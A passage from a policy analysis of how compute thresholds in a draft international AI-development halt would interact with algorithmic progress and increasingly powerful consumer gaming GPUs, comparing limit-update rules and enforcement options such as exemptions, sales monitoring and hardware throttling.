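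| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) | Judgement |

The last two intervals both start at 2×, so the rate could be slower than the draft agreement assumes. But the intervals are too wide for a regulator to use directly. After one year, a limit of 16 should fall to 8 if the rate is 2× a year, but to 0.32 if it is 50×. A single RTX 5090 would already exceed the lower limit.

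### Slower progress under a halt

All these estimates describe a period when thousands of researchers were trying to improve AI training and budgets were growing quickly. The draft agreement would restrict both. Its broad definition of controlled methods includes the selection and generation of training data, and better data may explain much of the measured progress. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, BERT. The small model kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of BERT's training computation.

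A cap on the size of training runs could slow progress too, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods at different scales. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

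A developer who trained larger transformers every year without inventing anything would have appeared to make steady algorithmic progress over the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown.

The paper finds that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. At that algorithmic rate, about 1.35× a year, the draft agreement's line would have more than four years before the curves cross. But a home machine with four RTX 5090s can do 10^16 FLOP in a few seconds. The agreement concerns runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and the paper's results imply about 2.2× a year at 10^23. Even that figure is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. They also left out better data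 and later training stages.

Some evidence suggests that progress can continue without larger training runs. According to the newsletter, models improved over the preceding year although training computation grew little, and better data is the more likely reason. Research on data needs fewer chips than frontier training, so a ban on it would be harder to enforce with hardware limits.

The model's smooth curves also leave out the risk of a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a research ban worked perfectly except for one secret discovery of that size in the first year, the danger curve would drop from 16 to 2.2, and the home machine would pass it after about 15 months instead of ten years. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because they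 could come with little warning. They also warn that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power than current methods, in which case no plausible hardware limit would hold.

### Running recent models on one gaming card

Limits on training don't stop people from running a model that someone else has trained and released. Epoch AI's estimate that one RTX 5090 can match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier comes from comparing benchmark scores of models small enough to fit on the card with those of the best models overall. Here are three examples from its data:

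| Measure | Leading model and date | Score | Small model that matched it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 52 | Qwen3 30B, July 2025 | 53 | 8 months |
| MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 75 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 76 | 9 months |
| LMArena, ratings by users | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 1,363 | 10 months |

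The data end in August 2025, so they don't show whether the lag has changed since.

The lag refers to access to finished models. A gaming card could not have trained these models in a practical time, and their developers used data centers. A halt on large training runs would therefore slow the supply of better small models but would not remove those already in circulation.

Scher and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would require much more intrusive measures. If the lag stayed at 6 to 12 months, governments would have about that long before an equally capable model fit on one gaming card.

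### Fixed and moving limits on training runs

A fixed limit on the size of training runs covers more models as those runs grow. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed this limit and the 10^26 FLOP limit used in the AI Diffusion Rule. They also tried a limit that moves with the frontier, covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

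They projected the world's total computing power for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals:

| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the frontier |
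|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Both fixed limits cover more new models each year than the year before, while the moving limit covers about 15 every year. The true numbers for the fixed limits may be higher, because the database includes only notable models. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, all the actual counts fell within the method's intervals.

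One response is to raise the fixed limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a proposal to move the EU limit to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The Act allows such updates but contains no formula for them. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the higher limit would cover 81 models at the end of 2028, roughly as many as the lower one covers at the end of 2026, so the change would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years.

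A limit that moves with the frontier keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the models below it become more capable every year. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving limit depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute size of a training run or from its closeness to the frontier. Frontier runs have grown 4–5× a year. At 4.5×, a limit tied to them would rise about 90-fold in three years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a run just under the limit would then achieve about 2,500 times as much effective training as before. That growth is acceptable under a reporting rule for the most advanced developers, but it would defeat an agreement meant to hold AI below a fixed level of danger.

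### Six update rules compared

The next table applies six rules to a hardware limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents. After three years, the strong home machine has 3.3 H100-equivalents. "Effective training" is how much the owner of the largest permitted set of undeclared chips can achieve in a given time, compared with the first day. It includes gains from both faster hardware and better algorithms.

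| Update rule | Limit after three years | Home machine as a share of the limit | Effective training, algorithms improving 3× a year | Effective training, algorithms improving 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 16 | 20% | 27× | 1.7× |
| Tied to the best consumer card | 31 | 11% | 52× | 3.3× |
| Tied to a share of world computing | 182 | 2% | 308× | 20× |
| Lowered with algorithmic progress | 0.6 at 3×, 9.3 at 1.2× | 550% or 35% | 1× | 1× |
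| Tied to a rival's best chip | 16–68 | 5–20% | 27–116× | 1.7–7.4× |
| Set by an expert body | No formula | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |

The third row uses a forecast, cited by Kumar and Manning, that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year. A treaty that restricted chip production would slow that growth. For the rival's chip, the lower figures apply if it does not improve, and the higher ones apply if it improves at the long-run pace of NVIDIA's data-center chips.

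**A fixed limit** is the hardest to manipulate, because changing it takes a public decision. Manufacturers can still design products to fit just under it, as NVIDIA did for China. In this model, the limit protects hobbyists for about ten years, but each better algorithm increases the effective training it permits. So it suits an agreement only if the ban on research works, and the 1.2× column shows how much difference the ban makes.

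**Tying the limit to the best consumer card** would keep ordinary owners below it indefinitely. Today's limit equals about 38 RTX 5090s, and the rule could keep it at 38 of whatever card is fastest. That would give NVIDIA control of the limit, because the company could raise it by adding extra 4-bit speed like the GB300's or by releasing a very expensive card that few people bought. A regulator could instead use the median card in use, which would be harder to manipulate and would rise more slowly. But any version would raise the limit while better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system.

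**A limit set as a share of frontier or world computing** would let the largest developers raise it by building more data centers or starting one unusually large training run. The size of the largest run is also erratic. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest run used 46% of all recorded training computation in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. World totals are steadier but hard to measure. The same paper gives two estimates of how fast the computing power used for AI grows, 3.4× and 6.3× a year, and limits based on them would differ by a factor of six after three years. This rule suits policies that aim to preserve a lead over competitors. It makes little sense under a halt, because it lets undeclared sets grow whenever the monitored data centers do.

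**Lowering the limit with algorithmic progress** is the only formula here that holds effective training constant. However, the limit would fall below the performance of home hardware after 1.7 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or after 5.6 years at 1.2× a year. Developers and the people who measure progress would also have great influence over the limit. A company could slow its decline by keeping its best methods secret, or speed it up by releasing small models tuned to the chosen benchmarks. Measurement also comes too late, because no one can see how much computation a method saves until it has produced a model.

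A limit tied to a rival's production, such as Moolenaar's rolling threshold, has a different purpose, which is to limit how much an exporter gives away by selling a chip. The rival can influence the limit by exaggerating or hiding its output, and American manufacturers would gain from high estimates of that output. Because the rule ignores both hardware and algorithmic progress, it could permit more dangerous training whenever the rival advances. It also has no obvious place in a treaty that includes the rival.

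**An expert body** could consider progress in both hardware and algorithms and respond to a breakthrough that no formula anticipated, but it would be vulnerable to political pressure. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would have vetoes, and they would also appoint the head of the technical body and could dismiss that person. Published estimates also vary widely, so a government that wanted larger undeclared clusters would have ample grounds to dispute a reduction.

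Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate such limits continually, tightening them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and loosening them if oversight works well. They discuss agreements based on chips with built-in security devices that can report or restrict what the chip does. Even under such an agreement, a country that disliked the limit and could make its own chips could produce them without the devices, so the limit has to remain acceptable to every major producer.

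An expert body combined with a scheduled reduction would probably work better than either alone. The treaty could lower the limit by a modest amount each year unless both governments agreed to suspend the cut, so a veto by one government would keep the limit falling rather than freeze it. The body would need emergency powers to respond to sudden breakthroughs. It should also publish the performance of home machines over time alongside its estimate of the performance that dangerous work requires, so that governments could see if the two were converging. The body could not stop them from meeting, and after that any limit low enough to stop dangerous work would also cover home machines.

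### Critics of compute limits, and the replies

Some critics argue that governments shouldn't base rules on computing power at all, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the amount needed for any given ability. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually help large training runs too, so developers with the most chips will stay ahead even as small developers become more capable. The leaders can also use their better models to build defences against what small developers can do. On this view, international rules only need to follow the frontier as it moves.

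The scale experiments support the first part of this reply, because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The second part depends on defence keeping up, which Scher and colleagues doubt will happen. They expect AI to help create at least one technology, possibly a biological weapon, for which attack is much easier than defence.

The reply also depends on the largest developers continuing to train better models that can protect everyone else. Under a halt they can't do this, while anyone who evades the research ban gets closer to matching them. The two-curve problem is therefore much more serious for the MIRI draft than for a rule meant only to supervise the leading companies.

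A different criticism is that computation is a poor proxy for danger. Ansari points out that the EU limit works only if regulators can measure training computation reliably, if the limit separates riskier models from safer ones, and if it keeps doing so as the field advances. He considers all three doubtful. Regulators currently rely on what developers report, and a developer can get around a limit by training a small model to imitate a large one or by splitting a run among several sites.

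Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while the size of a planned training run can be calculated in advance. That is a good reason to start with computation, but a particular limit won't stay right for long.

Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection that no technical definition of an AI chip can be precise enough. They say that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the US export rule of October 2023. This shows that a definition can cover the intended products for a while. NVIDIA's RTX 5090D suggests that legal workarounds didn't disappear entirely.

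## What can be done once consumer hardware falls inside the limit

Once home computers exceed a limit, governments can exempt them, measure something other than TPP, monitor purchases, build restrictions into the hardware, or enforce the limit against ordinary owners. Researchers have written little about which of these works best. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether people could also use consumer cards to break an agreement.

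### Exempting consumer products

An exemption for consumer chips needs a test that separates them from other chips. The US export rule already has one, based on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Aarne and Petrie think consumer chips may well become fast enough to meet a treaty's definition of an AI chip, but that governments could probably exempt them.

One argument against restricting new consumer cards is that it would do little to stop a malicious buyer, who could use old ones that governments could not realistically recall. Another is that the restrictions would cost money to administer, hurt trade and deprive legitimate users of computing power.

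Aarne and Petrie also think intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would probably soon notice a state or major company that used consumer chips on a large scale. The larger the buyer's share of the world's gaming cards, the more obvious the effort would be. People with small numbers of cards could still run models or do a little further training, but they are unlikely to pose a significant security threat if AI companies keep their powerful models secure.

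The exemption would require governments to make reasonable efforts to limit how useful consumer chips are for large-scale computing and to stop any single buyer from stockpiling them. Inspectors could, for example, ask distributors for proof that a random sample of their chips went to ordinary consumers.

There is also a practical argument for an exemption. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. To check how people use even a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would therefore have to rule out any secret cluster of 100 gaming cards. The paper also notes that a small fraction of the world's AI computing power could fall within the margin of error of the inspectors' methods. If so, an exemption gives up little that they could have verified.

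The argument about visible purchases works much better for a rule on the most advanced models than for a halt. At the per-card speed Luo and colleagues measured with 96 cards, about 600 RTX 5090s could reach the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban in 100 days. They would cost $1.2 million at the launch price. A group that large would probably run less efficiently, but even 1,000 cards bought through several shops would be hard to notice in a market from which IAPS thinks Chinese buyers could acquire millions. Securing new models also doesn't restrict access to the capable ones that developers have already released.

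*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that pooled gaming cards would cause major problems for verification and that efforts to prevent pooling could seriously intrude on privacy. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people will pool their hardware. But the paper says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect attempts to combine large amounts of it.

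### Measuring something other than TPP

A limit based on a different measure can exclude consumer hardware without referring to the buyer. The next table applies five possible tests to two data-center chips, a workstation card, a gaming card and a desktop computer. The thresholds are examples, except for the US level of 4,800. Training speed here means dense 8-bit speed with 32-bit running totals.

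| A chip counts if it has | H100 | H20 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio, 512 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A TPP of 4,800 or more | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Any HBM | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 80 GB or more of any memory | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| External links of 300 GB/s or more | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| A training speed of 500 TFLOP/s or more | yes | no | yes | no | no |

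The last result for the RTX PRO 6000 assumes that it runs at full speed with 32-bit totals, as NVIDIA's older professional cards do.

HBM cleanly separates data-center chips from consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues point out that large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix circuits make today's AI chips easy to identify. Gaming cards don't gain HBM as they get faster, so a test based on HBM wouldn't gradually come to cover consumer hardware. But it would exempt the RTX PRO 6000, which is faster than any gaming card, and would give manufacturers a good reason to sell more AI chips with GDDR memory. HBM could also return to gaming cards, since AMD used it in some of them in the 2010s.

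A test based on total memory works badly. With a threshold of 80 GB, it covers a Mac Studio but exempts an RTX 5090, which has more than twice the TPP and is much better suited to training.

US policy has combined thresholds for computing speed and networking before. According to Ansari, a 2023 executive order required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Reaching that computing speed would take about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

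The draft agreement counts chips together if they are in the same place *or* have fast connections. Requiring both would exempt a retailer's storeroom and a lecture hall full of laptops, because those machines have no fast links to each other. But an owner could connect the machines soon after an inspector left, and slow links hinder training less than they once did, as Covenant-72B showed.

Gaming cards train about 40–60% slower than their TPP suggests, and a limit on training speed would correct for this. If home machines double in speed every 3.2 years, they would take another 2.4 to 4.2 years to reach such a limit. But if NVIDIA's 2028 flagship brings an average improvement of 54%, it will reach about 645 TFLOP/s and exceed the example threshold in the table.

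IAPS warns that chip designers can get around technical definitions, and that warning applies to every row of the table. A government could make evasion harder by counting any chip that meets at least one of several tests, but each extra test would also catch more consumer hardware.

### Watching sales instead of possession

The draft agreement lets owners keep small sets of chips undeclared, but governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales to notice when someone builds up a covered cluster. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. They decided against registering every such chip and sale because they expect few chips of that speed to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters. They also rely on whistleblowers to report new ones.

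That expectation holds only until the public can buy chips this fast in shops. The next table estimates when that will happen, using the same launch dates as the earlier projections and assuming that each class keeps growing at its average rate since 2020. The laptop figure is based on a single step, from the RTX 4090 laptop chip to its successor.

| Product | Share of an H100's TPP | Growth per generation | First model above one H100-equivalent | Number that exceeds it together today |
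|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 42% | 72% | late 2030 | 3 |
| RTX 5080 | 23% | 37% | 2037 | 5 |
| RTX 5090 laptop chip | 23% | 33% | 2040 | 5 |
| RTX 5070 | 12% | 23% | about 2049 | 9 |

The later dates are very uncertain, but the duty would reach the most expensive gaming cards first and, for years, cover only those. Relatively few people buy them, so governments could monitor them much more easily than every graphics card.

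The last column matters because the notes can also be read as covering any *sale* that totals more than one H100-equivalent, whatever the speed of each chip. On that reading, an order for three RTX 5090s is already covered. This rule would target accumulation directly, and it wouldn't depend on when a single card reaches H100 speed. But a buyer could avoid it by ordering two cards at a time. To catch that, sellers would have to pool their records, which would create a privacy problem for everyone who buys a graphics card.

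Random checks would need less data. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for testing new chips for tampering, and it works just as well for their idea of checking distributors' sales. If inspectors check a share p of all cards, the chance that they check at least one of a hoarder's n cards is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Cards in the secret stockpile | Inspectors check 1 card in 1,000 | Inspectors check 1 card in 100 |
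|---|---|---|
| 38 (just over the 16-H100 line) | 4% | 32% |
| 600 (10^24 FLOP in about 100 days) | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every check on a hoarded card exposes the hoarder. A buyer could give false documents or buy second-hand. Even so, checking one card in a hundred, or 10,000 for every million sold, would make stockpiling several hundred new cards risky, though it would probably miss someone who bought just enough to exceed the 16-H100 line.

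Other articles in the draft require far more than reasonable efforts if gaming cards count as AI chips. Moving any AI chip requires 14 days' notice, and the treaty's technical body must approve each transfer. That body would also track every newly made AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Taken literally, these rules would stop someone from selling a used RTX 5090 to a friend without permission and would keep new gaming cards out of homes. Scher and colleagues clearly had data-center chips in mind, so the annex that defines AI chips would have to exempt gaming cards from these articles.

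### Limiting the hardware itself

A manufacturer can make a graphics card slower at one kind of work without slowing it at others. NVIDIA tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards it wanted to sell to gamers. Miners earn coins by doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations, and a card's speed at this is called its hash rate.

Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that NVIDIA would cut the new RTX 3060's hash rate by about half for Ethereum, the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. NVIDIA's driver software would recognise the Ethereum algorithm and slow it down, while games would run at full speed. The company also introduced separate mining processors, without display outputs, for miners to buy instead.

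The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By mid-March, NVIDIA had accidentally released a driver that removed the card's limit on Ethereum mining in some configurations. The company told TechRadar that the driver contained code meant for internal development (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, a later driver restored the limit.

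In May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to three faster cards, the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would apply only to newly made cards, so those already sold kept their full speed.

Miners eventually overcame most of the limit. NVIDIA formally removed it with new drivers in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), PC Gamer measured an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate on a closely related currency before and after the change. It rose from 75 to 103 million hashes per second, so the old driver had been reducing the card's mining speed by about 27%, well short of half. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limiter hadn't held for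 long but had still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners.

A limiter for AI training would be harder to make work. Ethereum mining used one known algorithm that games didn't need, whereas AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which recent games also use to improve their graphics. AI developers also change their training methods constantly. NVIDIA was able to drop its limiter after 20 months because the reason for it had disappeared, but a treaty might need one to last for decades.

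Restrictions built into the chip have held up better than those in software. Luo and colleagues got around two restrictions in NVIDIA's driver, but not the one in the chip that halves its speed when it keeps totals in 32 bits. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep such restrictions, because they want companies to buy the more expensive data-center chips. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to sell AI hardware to China.

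Recent research suggests that a chip could slow AI work only when necessary. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 running language models and restricted its cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80% slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast it generated text. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed text generation but hardly affected prompt reading. The extra circuits would be tiny, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second.

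Ma and Forzani want to restrain AI systems that misbehave in data centers, so their results don't show how a gaming card would perform. Like prompt reading, training handles many pieces of text at once, so a smaller cache might slow training too, but it could also slow games.

Their method relies on another system to decide when to slow the chip, which may be the harder problem on a consumer card. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from data centers whose operators cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people who disguise their work. A limiter that wrongly slowed just 1% of gamers' cards would also annoy the owners of 10,000 cards in every million.

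A chip could count all its operations and stop at a set total, so it would not need to recognise training. Ansari describes one design whose security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but finds that such meters still need research and development. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough chips to have them. Under the two-curve model, they would arrive in time only if algorithms improved slowly. A meter would also have to distinguish a student who plays games every evening from someone who trains a model every night, unless the permitted total were high enough for both.

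Game consoles offer a simpler model. Their makers lock them so that owners can't easily run arbitrary software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments encourage manufacturers to sell most consumer AI chips in a similarly restricted form, perhaps through a small tax on chips that can run any program or have fast networking.

The tax would work by steering ordinary buyers toward locked machines, which would leave fewer unlocked cards for anyone to stockpile. It wouldn't deter a determined evader. A 5% tax, for example, would add about $3,800 to the cost of 38 RTX 5090s. Students, independent researchers and small companies would lose most, because they often buy gaming cards for their ability to run any program. It's unclear how many gamers would accept a locked PC to save 5%.

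### Restricting new consumer chips or lowering the limit

Some people would accept restrictions on consumer hardware, including the contributor to the book's draft treaty who was willing to ban the fastest gaming cards. Slower games would be a small sacrifice for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues also allow for a lower limit of perhaps 8 H100-equivalents, which 19 RTX 5090s would exceed.

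A government could leave existing cards alone and forbid manufacturers to sell faster ones. How much time this would gain depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table uses the earlier two-curve model, in which a home machine with four RTX 5090s eventually becomes powerful enough for dangerous training:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Curves cross if home machines keep improving | Curves cross if they stop improving |
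|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 years | never |
| 1.2× | 5.6 years | 12.3 years |
| 2× | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 3× | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A freeze on consumer hardware more than doubles the time available if a research ban slows algorithmic progress to 1.2× a year, but adds about four months if progress is 3× a year. Aarne and Petrie's objection therefore seems right when research continues freely, because the cards people already own would soon be enough, but it is weaker if a research ban works.

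Lowering the limit would also affect existing cards, but the lower limit would be much harder to enforce, since even 16 H100s are hard for inspectors to find. Electricity use would help them little, because a machine with four RTX 5090s draws about as much power as a large electric heater, and Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Governments would have to search homes or rely on informers, and nearly everyone they investigated would be a gamer or a video editor.

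Owners would also expect compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays the owners. Compensation at the launch price would cost about $2 billion for every million RTX 5090s, which a government worried about human extinction could easily afford. Political opposition would probably be a bigger obstacle than the expense.

For small business clusters, the draft suggests moving the chips to a monitored data center and letting the owner use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This could work for a company that trains models, but a gamer would need a fast connection and would notice the delay.

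### When each choice works

An exemption with checks on large purchases is probably enough for a rule that follows the most advanced models. A halt needs more, because a few hundred gaming cards can exceed its training limit. The most practical combination would probably exempt ordinary owners, check bulk sales at random, and use restrictions in the chip to keep new gaming cards slow at training.

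| Choice | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt consumer products | Dangerous training needs many thousands of cards, and governments can spot stockpiles of that size | A few hundred cards are enough |
| Count only chips with HBM | AI chips keep using HBM and consumer products don't | Manufacturers build fast AI chips with GDDR |
| Require both speed and fast links | Dangerous training needs fast links, and inspectors can check connections | Training over slow links becomes efficient |
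| Measure training speed | Number formats stay stable, and a few extra years are enough | Developers learn to train in 4-bit arithmetic |
| Watch sales | Evaders need hundreds of new cards, and sellers keep honest records | Evaders need only a few dozen, or buy second-hand |
| Slow AI work in hardware | The restriction is in the chip, and older cards are too slow to matter | The chip can't distinguish training from games |
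| Sell locked consumer machines | Most buyers accept them, and unlocked cards become scarce | Large stocks of older cards stay in use |
| Restrict new consumer chips | A research ban keeps algorithmic progress slow | Cards that people already own are enough |
| Lower the limit | The public accepts searches and governments pay compensation | Owners hide their cards and neighbours don't report them |
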